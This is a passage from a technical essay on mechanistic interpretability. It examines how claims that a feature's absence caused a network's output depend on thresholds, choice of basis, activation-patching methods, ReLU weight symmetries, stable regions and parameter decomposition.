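Ablation experiments can hide the ambiguity in the same way as a randomised trial. Zeroing the "known name" component sets it to one of the many values that count as off, and the experiment returns one number. But a network is easier to check than a patient, because the researcher can see the projection that the threshold discarded. To test whether the threshold has merged different states, they can take several inputs on which the latent is off, swap the discarded projections between them, and check whether the reader's output changes.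 If the output moves from 1 to 0.6, for example, the latent's zero covers states that affect the network differently.

A small amount of ambiguity may be acceptable. Dong points out that coarse variables are easier to measure, simplify causal models and reveal patterns that cover many cases, so researchers have to weigh these advantages against precision. With a threshold of 0.01 and a weight of −2, values between zero and the threshold change the unit's output by at most 0.02, which hardly matters when the default output is 1.

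Ambiguity can also come from the concept. In Dong's example, people who disagree about what race is would also disagree about what it means to intervene on it. "Known name" is a milder case. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found some features for known entities and others for known answers. Switching off "known" could mean switching off only the entity features or both groups, and the two experiments may affect refusal differently.

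Merged variables can make causes look like effects. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, consider data on total cholesterol and two diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. The two diseases are unrelated, but each is correlated with total cholesterol, and they are correlated with each other among people with the same total. From this pattern, a standard algorithm wrongly identifies the diseases as causes of total cholesterol. Knowing the order of a network's layers rules out this particular mistake.

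### Merging as a formal operation

The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to guard against explanations unrelated to what happens inside the model. The theory maps states of the detailed model to states of the simple one, and many detailed states may map to the same simple state.

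The basic requirement is that two procedures give the same result. In the first, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the outcome into the simple model's terms. In the second, we translate the starting state, make the corresponding intervention in the simple model, and compute the outcome. The map fails this requirement if it merges two projections that lead to different outcomes in the simple model's terms, because one intervention in the simple model then corresponds to two interventions on the network with different results.

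A causal claim can fail when only the feature's values are merged but hold when the outcome's values are merged too. Take a simple model with two variables, "known name" (on or off) and "decline" (fires or doesn't fire), and one rule, that the unit fires exactly when the feature is off. Suppose the feature counts as on when the projection $t$ is at least 0.5. The unit's output is above zero for every projection below 0.5 and zero from 0.5 upwards. The simple model is therefore exactly right for both readers, even though the table above shows outputs from 0 upwards for the same threshold.

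This works only for a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.2, the values 0.3 and 0.6 would both count as on, although of the two, the unit fires only at 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, both would count as off. So "the unit fired because the feature was off" is precise and true if "off" means below 0.5. But "the unit fired at 1 because the feature was off" is not, because the unit outputs 0.4 at $t = 0.3$.

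### Mixing variables together

Relabelling and merging both treat one variable at a time. Spirtes also considers replacing two variables, such as height and weight, with two combinations of them, such as their sum and difference. This loses no information, because the height and weight can be calculated from the sum and difference.

His worked example has two particles with positions $P_1$ and $P_2$, and two new variables:

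$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2.$$

If the positions are 2 and 3, then $C = 7$ and $D = 8$. Moving the first particle to 0 while keeping the second fixed changes $C$ to 3 and $D$ to 6, so an intervention on one variable in the old description is an intervention on two variables in the new one. Likewise, changing $C$ while keeping $D$ fixed means moving both particles.

Each complete activation vector has exactly one set of coordinates in any given basis, so if replacing vector $x$ with vector $x'$ changes the output, it does so in every basis. A claim about changing one variable alone may not hold after a change of basis, because "alone" means holding fixed the other variables in that basis. In the rotated axes of the previous section, no edit to a single coordinate was equivalent to editing "known name" alone.

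There is a less obvious effect on claims about absence. Let $t$ be the "known name" projection again and $s$ an "athlete" projection, which is 1 for athletes and 0 for everyone else. Suppose a dictionary has a "famous athlete" latent,

$$m = \max(0,\ t + s - 1).$$

The latent is 1 for a famous athlete at (1, 1) and off for an unknown athlete at (0, 1), for whom the "decline" unit outputs 1. Whether the unit would still have fired if the latent had been on at 0.5 depends on what else the intervention leaves unchanged.

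| Left unchanged | Vector $(t, s)$ after raising $m$ to 0.5 | "Decline" output |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | (0.5, 1) | 0 |
| $t$ | (0, 1.5) | 1 |
| $t - s$ | (0.25, 1.25) | 0.5 |

The latent has the same definition and is off on the same inputs in all three rows, but "the unit fired because 'famous athlete' was off" is true in the first row and false in the second. Dong describes the same difficulty for a variable that is the sum of two others. If we hold one of the two fixed, an intervention on the sum becomes an intervention on the other variable.

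Spirtes shows that the problem can be symmetrical. Let $A$ and $B$ be unconnected variables with two possible values, and let $C$ record whether they differ. We can describe the system completely with either $A$ and $C$ or $B$ and $C$. Changing $C$ alone means changing $B$ if we use $A$ and $C$, and changing $A$ if we use $B$ and $C$, and there is no reason to prefer either description.

Two sparse autoencoders can each have a latent with the same encoder row, which determines when the latent is on, but a different decoder column, as in the table. Researchers using the two autoencoders would agree, for every input, on whether the feature was absent, but would disagree about what its absence caused. Reporting the decoder direction along with the latent's activity removes the ambiguity.

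### Is one set of variables the right one?

In Spirtes's example, most people would say that the positions are the real variables and the combinations are artificial. One reason is that the particles are in different places, so changing $C$ without changing $D$ means moving both at once in a coordinated way, which no signal travelling between them could arrange. Spirtes doesn't think this settles which variables are real in other sciences. Intelligence and personality don't occupy separate regions of space, and a drug might well change total cholesterol while leaving the difference between its two components the same.

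Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models, a general class in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes and an error term. These models also have several equivalent sets of variables, which suggests that there is no single correct set. Eberhardt then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between them.

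Being able to intervene on a direction in a network hardly helps us choose between descriptions, because code that overwrites the projection on the "known name" direction is no harder to write than code that overwrites the projection on a direction 45 degrees away from it.

Simplicity is a more useful criterion for choosing variables. Spirtes takes a system in which $A$ causes $B$ and describes it with the same kind of mixture as for the particles. Once the system has settled, the new variables seem to influence each other in a loop, and the usual methods for inferring causes become less informative or stop working. In the running example, the "decline" unit depends on one variable in the original axes and on two in the turned axes. Philosophers have also proposed preferring variables whose effects are stable, which favors the original axes too. Raising $t$ has the same effect on the unit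 whether or not the name belongs to an athlete, but the effect of raising one turned coordinate depends on the other, because the unit's output can't go below zero.

But both criteria favour "known name" because of this reader. For a unit with weights along the turned axis $(1, 1)$, the turned description would be simpler and more stable. The best description for one reader may not be the best for the whole network, so the choice of variables, like the choice of threshold, has to be stated relative to an effect.

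### A dormant direction that changes the output

A mixed direction can pass an intervention test for an unexpected reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies activation patching along a direction. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the projection on that direction with its value from another input, and checks whether the output changes as if the feature had changed.

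Their toy network has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The output always equals the input. The first unit varies with $x$ but has no effect on the output, so it is called disconnected. The second is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't, so it is called dormant. The third carries the signal from the input to the output.

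Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, inserting the value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch appears to transfer the feature, although it did not touch the unit that carries it. The difference between the two inputs came from the disconnected unit, and the patch moved half of it into the dormant unit, which changed the output.

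The dormant unit also shows a weakness of claims about absence. Its being off counts as a cause of the output of 1 under the interventionist test, because setting $h_2$ to 2 would have changed the output to 5. But the unit is off on every input, so its absence can't explain why the network produced 1 on this input and 5 on another.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. They used the same task as Li and Janson, in which the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name that occurs only once. Earlier work had identified the attention heads that pass on the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant contribution from the block of neurons in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched this block for a direction that would switch the position when patched. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction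 to produce a desired output. In the table, 0 per cent means that a patch left the model's preference for the correct name unchanged, and 100 per cent means that it removed the preference.

| What they patched in layer 8 | Reduction in the preference for the correct name |
|---|---|
| The whole block of neurons | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% |
| Its remaining part alone | 13.5% |

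The block has 3,072 neurons but writes into a space of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. A search can therefore combine a dormant direction with any of many disconnected ones. The same search in the residual stream found a direction that reached 140.7 per cent, and 127.5 per cent without its disconnected part. The paper regards that direction as a faithful representation of the feature.

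### Whether the dormant pathway is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the result in the neuron block an interpretability illusion, but note in a footnote that the distinction between illusory and real directions is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the three hidden axes exchanges the roles. We can check this by taking the patched direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ as one axis and adding the axes $(1, -1, 2)/\sqrt{6}$ and $(1, -1, -1)/\sqrt{3}$. Along the first added axis, the activation varies but has no effect on the output. Along the second, it is always zero but could have an effect if it were not. The supposedly illusory direction now carries the signal, and the original third unit is a blend of the disconnected and dormant axes.

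So within the toy network, which feature is absent depends on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues argue that real networks are different, because a rotation that exchanged the roles would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as a neuron block and the residual stream. They also consider another description, in which the neuron block contains two active directions whose effects normally cancel. They find this implausible for real models, because nearly every neuron block between two communicating components would need such a pair.

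Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the charge against methods such as DAS. They argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The rotation lends some support to the first objection, because a test that depends on how a direction splits into disconnected and dormant parts is inconclusive in a network where those parts can be swapped.

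Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide evidence on the second point by comparing each learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation vector from the other input. Whole-state patching requires no training or choice of axes, so its effect is the same in every description. They prove that if the output changes in proportion to the state, the effects of patching parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

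This matches the result for GPT-2. In layer 8, the learned direction has an effect of 46.7 per cent, while the whole block has an effect of −8 per cent. If the effects added up, the rest of the block would have an effect of about −55 per cent. A researcher who reported only the learned direction would miss that the rest of the state cancels it in the normal run.

Patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one learned direction moved the model's answer three times as far as copying the entire final state. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the training objective. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input, the learned effect at the final state came close to the network's own in tests on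 fourteen models. Training with cross-entropy also produced effects at places inside the networks where patching the whole state had none.

These results shift the dispute towards what a patch can establish and away from whether a dormant direction is real. An effect of 46.7 per cent shows that the network would respond to such a change, but the comparison with the whole state is needed to show whether the network ever makes that change itself.

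### Why the mapping needs limits

The mixtures so far have all been linear, but causal abstraction lets a researcher use any map, however complicated, to translate activation vectors into features. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm. If any map is allowed, then, we would learn nothing about a network from its passing the test.

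Suppose a model answers questions about familiar names and declines those about unfamiliar ones, and a researcher claims that it works by counting letters. On this account, the model computes two variables. $E$ is "yes" if the name has an even number of letters. $V$ is "yes" if the name is familiar and has an even number of letters, or is unfamiliar and has an odd number. The model then answers if $E$ and $V$ are both "yes" or both "no". This rule matches the model's behaviour for every name because $V$ was defined to make it do so.

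"Michael Batkin" has 13 letters and is unfamiliar, so $E$ is "no", $V$ is "yes", and the model declines. On the letter-counting account, changing $E$ to "yes" while keeping $V$ fixed would make the model answer. An unrestricted map can translate that edit into the activation vector of any familiar name with an even number of letters, such as "Serena Williams". The model then answers, as predicted. The map can produce the predicted result for every edit of either variable, so the experiment seems to confirm that the model declined because the "even number of letters" feature was off.

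This result depends entirely on the map. Each name has its own activation vector, so a flexible enough map can compute any property of the name from that vector, whether or not the network uses the property. The intervention then changes much more than the letter count, because it replaces an unfamiliar name with a famous one.

Interpretability researchers usually avoid this by requiring the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues argue that linearity is an assumption about how networks encode information, which the theory of causal abstraction doesn't supply. Without it, researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in the map in exchange for a better match. A survey by Barez and colleagues found mixed evidence for the assumption, so a linear map may miss features that a network does use. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Sutter and colleagues also observed that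 a linear map can sometimes match the algorithm more often than the network gives the right answer, which suggests that the map has learned part of the task.

To claim that a feature's absence caused something, researchers need limits on how they identified the feature as well as a successful intervention. They can fix the family of maps before looking at the effects, and provide independent evidence that the network stores the feature in that form. They can also find the direction without optimizing it to change the output, for example by taking the difference between activations on familiar and unfamiliar names, and then test its effect on names not used to find it. For comparison, they can report the effect of copying the whole state.

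For "known name", these limits rule out the letter-counting account as long as no single direction separates names with even and odd numbers of letters. They don't rule out the axes turned by 45 degrees, since those are linear too. To exclude them, a researcher has to show that the "decline" unit responds to $t$ but not to changes at right angles to it. This is a measurement on the network, and its result is the same in any dictionary.

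## Notions of absence fixed by the network itself

How strongly the "decline" unit responds to $t$ does not depend on the choice of dictionary, and whether something is "off" might not either. A neuron can output exactly zero. The output can stay the same over a region of activations. Some weights may have no effect for a given input, and a neuron can fire because a concept is missing from the input. None of these four facts requires a dictionary, but each depends on something else.

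### Units that output zero

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number $z$, then outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Training sets the weights, so a researcher doesn't choose when the output is zero. But many settings of the weights compute the same function. If different units were off under these settings for the same input, a unit being off would only reflect which setting the network has.

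Two changes to the weights are always harmless, as *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) explains. One is to reorder the units of a layer along with their weights. The other is to multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number $\lambda$ and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. If the outgoing weight is $a$, then

$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \frac{a}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z).$$

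In the rectified version of the running example, a neuron outputs $\max(0, t)$ and the "decline" unit gives it a weight of −2. With $\lambda = 10$, the neuron outputs $\max(0, 10t)$ and the weight is −0.2. At $t = 0.3$ the neuron's value goes from 0.3 to 3, so with a threshold of 0.35 it would count as off in the first network and on in the second. Exact zeros don't have this problem, because multiplying by a positive number never changes whether a value is zero.

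Some networks use tanh units, which map $z$ to a value between −1 and 1. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, we can reverse the signs of a unit's incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights without changing the network's function. A unit that output −0.66 would then output 0.66. Whether a tanh unit is "positively" or "negatively" active is therefore a convention, like the sign of an entry in a signed dictionary. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function have the same weights up to reordering and sign flips.

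The same flip changes a ReLU unit's output. At $z = 0.8$ the unit outputs 0.8, but $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.8)$ is 0. *Normal Alignment* (2026), a paper on copying networks from their outputs, describes the flip as exchanging the unit's active and inactive sides, which no change to the outgoing weights can undo. If reordering and positive rescaling were the only changes that preserve a network's outputs, corresponding units in equivalent ReLU networks would always be off for the same inputs.

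### Turning a unit around

They are not the only ones, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = z + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z).$$

If $z$ is positive, the last term is zero and both sides equal $z$. If $z$ is negative, the two terms on the right cancel. So wherever a network can add a multiple of $z$ by some other route, it can replace a unit with one that is on exactly when the original was off. In the running example, the input to the "decline" unit becomes

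$$1 - 2\max(0, t) = 1 - 2t - 2\max(0, -t).$$

| Projection $t$ | Original unit, $\max(0, t)$ | Flipped unit, $\max(0, -t)$ | Added linear term, $-2t$ | "Decline" output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1 |

The original and flipped networks compute the same function of $t$. At $t = -0.8$, the natural account of the original network is that nothing inhibited its default output of 1. In the flipped network, a unit that detects unfamiliar names is on and lowers the output by 1.6, while the linear term raises it by 1.6.

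A spare neuron can provide the linear route. If its added constant is 10, it outputs $t + 10$ for every $t$ above −10, so it stays on for realistic inputs, and subtracting 10 later leaves $t$. The residual stream also carries each block's input past the block, but its weight is fixed at one, so training can't store the term $-2t$ there.

Sometimes no extra route is needed. The three-unit networks

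$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y)$$

and

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$$

are equal for all $x$ and $y$, because the linear terms from the three flips add up to zero. At $x = 1$, $y = 2$, the units in the first network are at 1, 2 and 0, and those in the second are at 0, 0 and 3. The survey reports a theorem that two-layer ReLU networks have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling unless two neurons switch at exactly the same inputs. That condition needs an addition, since these three units switch along three different lines.

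Such exact cancellations between weights are unlikely to arise by chance in a trained network. For deeper networks, the survey cites proofs that some architectures have a non-negligible share of weight settings with no hidden symmetries. So a zero in a ReLU network usually means something definite about the network as trained. The identity is a bigger problem for researchers who write their own description of a block of neurons, because they can add linear terms freely.

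It also holds for GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. GELU is one of the smooth functions that language models use in place of ReLU, and these functions almost never output exactly zero.

### Bends are easier to find than active sides

Researchers who try to copy a network using only its outputs run into this ambiguity. The output of a two-layer ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay on, and its slope changes where a unit switches on or off. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) describes a two-step method for recovering such a network. The first step finds where the slope changes, which gives each unit's weights up to a sign, and the second finds the signs.

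A one-dimensional example shows why two steps are needed. The function $-2\max(0, t)$ has slope 0 to the left of zero and −2 to the right, while $-2\max(0, -t)$ has slope 2 to the left and 0 to the right. Both slopes fall by 2 at $t = 0$, so measurements near the bend give its position and size but not which side is active. To find the active side, we have to know how much of the remaining slope comes from other units.

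*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extraction a three-Layer ReLU Network* (2021) gives a method for three-layer networks that avoids trying every combination of the units' signs. Twenty units have more than a million combinations. Earlier methods either tried every combination or limited the number of units, according to the paper.

It is harder to tell which side of a ReLU unit's bend is the active one when the attacker sees only the network's predicted class. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an existing heuristic for this case. The attacker starts at the bend and takes a small step to each side. The unit passes the change on to the next layer only on the active side, so a later unit should switch sooner there. The heuristic can fail because each step also changes the other units in the same layer.

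For an ordinary layered network, outputs alone normally determine when a unit is off, though less directly than they determine where it bends. Even after a flip with a linear term, all descriptions divide the inputs at each bend in the same way, but they may differ in which side counts as "off".

### Flat regions

Language models also have something like an inactive side on a larger scale. Moving an activation vector a small distance often hardly affects the output until the vector reaches a boundary, where the output changes sharply. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the activation vectors $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer and ran the rest of the model on mixtures $A + \alpha(B - A)$ for 50 values of $\alpha$ between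 0 and 1. For each mixture, they measured how far the activations after the last layer had moved from those for $A$.

For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output barely moved at first, then jumped and levelled off again. For two sentences that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", it changed steadily. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, the jump was sharper in larger models. It was almost missing in models with random weights and sharpened over training, so the models learn the flat regions.

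The regions also seem much larger than those defined by individual neurons. Along a path that crossed one sharp boundary, hundreds or thousands of neuron gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign. But Janiak and colleagues compared the gates only at the ends of each path, so the count doesn't show how many changed sign within the flat stretches.

Flat regions could set a threshold without a dictionary. We could call a feature effectively absent as long as adding a little of its direction leaves the output unchanged, and let the network determine how much is "a little". In the running example, this works for the rectified reader when $t$ is below zero, since its output stays at 1.

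But the same reader is also flat above $t = 0.5$, where its output is 0 and the name is familiar. The linear reader is flat only above 0.5. At $t = 0$, its output falls by 2 for each unit of $t$, so it has no flat region where the feature is missing. A reader can be flat because the feature is absent or because there is already so much of it that a small change makes no difference.

### Are flat regions arranged around features?

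A network that stores features in superposition has to keep interference from building up while still responding to real features. It should therefore be more sensitive to a push along one feature's direction than to a push of the same size along a mixture of feature directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six models with up to nine billion parameters.

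They rotated an activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which activations near the output had changed by more than a set amount. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the pushes needed along each direction alone, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the parts of a mixed push that is just large enough. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

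$$\left(\frac{s_1}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{s_2}{r_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $p$ is 2, the two directions have no special status, because an equal mixture works as well as either one after we correct for their different sensitivities. If $p$ is larger, an equal mixture has to be longer by a factor of $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ to work as well.

In Gemma 2 9B, the median $p$ was 2.30 for directions computed from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and 2.19 for frequently active SAE latents. For random directions and for the main directions of variation in the data, it was between 1.97 and 2.02. The result for contrasting prompts held in all six models. When the researchers gradually rotated these directions towards random ones, $p$ fell to 2.

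The effect is small, however. With $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture has to be about 5 per cent longer than a push along a single direction. In a toy model with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, or 12 to 15 per cent, and $p$ fell when the test directions were slightly wrong. Nobody knows the exact feature directions in language models, so the figures for them are probably too low.

The measured extent of a flat region also depends on the cut-off the researcher chooses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first tried one cut-off for all directions, but sensitivities differed by a factor of up to about 70, so some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost immediately. They settled on a separate cut-off for each pair, equal to half the smaller of the pair's two largest responses. Halving or doubling this cut-off did not change their main conclusion, but it would move the edge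 of the flat region for any particular feature.

They also point out that the flat regions may have nothing to do with error correction. Training could have made the models generally robust, or later layers could be pulling unusual activations back towards the ones that normally occur. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) supports the second explanation, reporting that natural activations lie in distinct basins that attract nearby activations and that steering a model moves activations from one basin to another. Adjusting the steering strength to cross between basins switched languages more effectively than using a fixed strength.

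*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found weaker plateaus around activation vectors built from SAE latents than around real ones. A researcher who builds a "feature absent" state from latents may therefore get a state that the network responds to differently from any real absence. Janiak and colleagues saw similar plateaus in several other model families but called Gemma a notable exception, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

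### Weights that an input does not use

Parameter decomposition looks for absence in the weights. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents,

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}.$$

Part $c$ takes the dot product of the incoming activation vector $x$ with $V_c$, then adds that multiple of $U_c$ to the output. The method also optimizes the parts so that each input needs as few of them as possible.

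Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define "needs" through removal. Each part has a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 on each input. They multiply the part by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1, and require the network's output to stay approximately the same for every choice of the $r_c$. A part with an importance of 0 is inactive, so removing it completely or partly, alone or with other inactive parts, makes no difference. A part with an importance of 1 has to stay in full.

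We can treat the weight of −2 from $t$ to the linear reader as one part. If we multiply this weight by $m$, the reader computes $\max(0,\ 1 - 2mt)$.

| Projection $t$ | Output with the part | Output without it | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |

The part is inactive at 0 and active at −0.8, so we don't have to decide whether a negative projection means the feature is absent or its opposite is present. At $t = 2$, a quarter of the weight is enough to keep the unit off, so the part's causal importance is lower than at $t = 0.5$ even though the name is more familiar. Causal importance measures how much of a part is needed to preserve the output, which can be low even when the feature is very strong.

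The requirement covers every combination of removals because two parts can cancel each other out. In the flipped version of the running example, at $t = -0.8$, one part lowers the "decline" unit's input by 1.6 and another raises it by 1.6. Removing both leaves the output at 1, but removing only the first gives 2.6 and removing only the second gives 0, so both count as active. In the original version, which computes the same function, the weight from the "known" unit is inactive. Which parts are inactive therefore depends on the network's weights as well as the function it computes.

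### How firmly a part is inactive

A follow-up, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), applied a stricter form of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It trained the parts against ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible. About 10,000 parts were in use, with an average of 205 (2 per cent) needed per token.

They then tested the result by searching for the most harmful way to ablate inactive parts. They measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. So ablating some combinations of supposedly inactive parts changes the output drastically, and a long enough search finds these combinations.

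Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but they don't think complete robustness is the ideal. Parts that an input doesn't use still contribute small amounts of interference, and a determined search can find combinations of these that change the output. They conclude that inactive parts are slightly involved in the computation, in ways that matter only in very rare cases. This is a reasonable way to describe a model, but it means that "inactive" holds only up to a tolerance and for the ablations that someone is likely to perform.

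How strongly a part responds to the incoming activations needs a separate measure from its importance, because a part can respond strongly and still have an importance near zero if later parts of the network cancel its effect. In some decompositions, a single part seemed to do one job when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative. The signed latents of Wieciech and colleagues did the same.

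Redundancy is another difficulty. If either of two parts is enough to produce the right output, removing one is harmless but removing both is not, so they can't both be inactive. The method favours as few active parts as possible, so it tends to keep one and count the other as inactive, but the definition doesn't determine which.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) trained a small model with two attention layers, randomly dropping one or the other during training so that each learned to copy the same number and could back up the other. Their decomposition, a variant that explains only a chosen set of inputs, missed many of the attention parts. They also found preliminary signs of hidden backups in how a language model handles CSS, the code that sets the style of web pages.

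Training runs with different random starts also produce different parts. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that, for the four-layer model, the best matches between two runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Some of the difference is harmless, because when several parts implement one mechanism, only their sum has to be the same.

Scaling the method up has weakened the definition of absence. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed single weight matrices in models up to Qwen3-8B. They used an encoder similar to a BatchTopK SAE to decide which parts are active, and dropped the ablation-based training objectives because these had mixed or negative effects. A judge model could pick the odd example out of five for 62 per cent of their parts in Gemma 2 2B, against 20 per cent, the level of chance, for the earlier method. The parts are easier to interpret,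 but an inactive part is now one that the encoder left out, which doesn't guarantee that removing it is harmless.

### Can an inactive part matter?

By definition, removing an inactive part changes nothing beyond the tolerances above. Its inactivity can still matter, because the output might have been different if the part had been active. At $t = 0$, the linear reader's weight of −2 is inactive, and the unit outputs 1 whether or not the weight exists. If $t$ had been 0.5, the weight would have reduced the unit's output to 0.

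Removing the weight shows what would happen if the network lacked this connection, while raising $t$ shows what would happen if the connection had something to act on. Changing the multiplier $m$ in parameter decomposition can show only the first, because scaling a contribution of zero always gives zero. Attribution graphs leave out silent inhibitors for the same reason.

As a result, a list of active parts can account for the model's output and still leave out the explanation we want. For the unfamiliar name, the list would contain the default of 1, because Bushnaq and colleagues' 2025 method treats such constants as active on every input. That list is enough to reproduce the refusal. To explain why the model refused this name but answered a question about Michael Jordan, we also need the part that was active for Jordan and inactive here.

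Comparing the two prompts gives candidates, but not every inactive part is a candidate. A part may be inactive because it receives no input, as at $t = 0$, or because it responds and something later suppresses its effect. The refusal can result from the part not being switched on only in the first case, and even then we have to check that raising its input would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that ablating weights, unlike zero or mean ablation, avoids choosing a baseline for activations. This is true when we remove a part, but when we switch on a part that was silent, we have to choose a value for its input, which again sets a baseline.

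### Neurons that respond to a missing concept

The last candidate is encoded absence, described by Hesse and colleagues, in which adding a concept to the input lowers a neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs a positive input as well as a negative weight. The positive input may come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a constant, as in the "decline" unit.

Networks can learn to detect a feature's absence through a negative connection to a channel that responds to it, without anyone building this in. Hesse and colleagues trained a two-layer image network to tell whether a picture contained a green pixel. Each picture also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive connection to a channel that responded to red and blue and a negative one to a channel that responded to green. On pictures without a green pixel, a standard attribution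 method, which highlights the parts of an input that contribute to an output, marked only the red and blue pixels, because there was no green pixel to mark. Applying the method to pictures that did contain a green pixel revealed that pixel's negative effect on the output.

The other output, for "green pixel present", had also learned a negative connection to red and blue, although those colours gave no information about the right answer. A network can therefore encode an absence that is not useful evidence.

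For a larger test, they used three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each channel or neuron in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. The patch was either random or among those that activated the channel or neuron least. The table shows the average activation.

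| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches for all 512 channels in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 channels in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

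### What the counts measure

These numbers show that inhibition is nearly universal in such networks, but they are weaker evidence that the networks use nearly every channel to check that something is missing. The definition counts any family of input patterns with a shared effect on the neuron as a concept, whether or not a person would recognise it. Almost any neuron with some negative weights will satisfy this definition for some pattern. The researchers also chose the patches for their low activations.

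In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) argue that, because a ReLU discards negative values, negative weights matter where excitation and inhibition meet, since the neuron would have fired there without them. The patch test meets this condition because it adds the patches to images that activate the neuron strongly, but looking only for the inputs with the lowest values does not.

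Negative weights can also serve to cancel interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute value of six numbers. With 12 hidden units this is easy, since

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

and each output depended only on its own input. With fewer hidden units, inputs shared them, and unrelated inputs began to send both positive and negative contributions to the same output. A researcher could read such a negative contribution as an encoded absence, when it only makes up for the network's lack of space.

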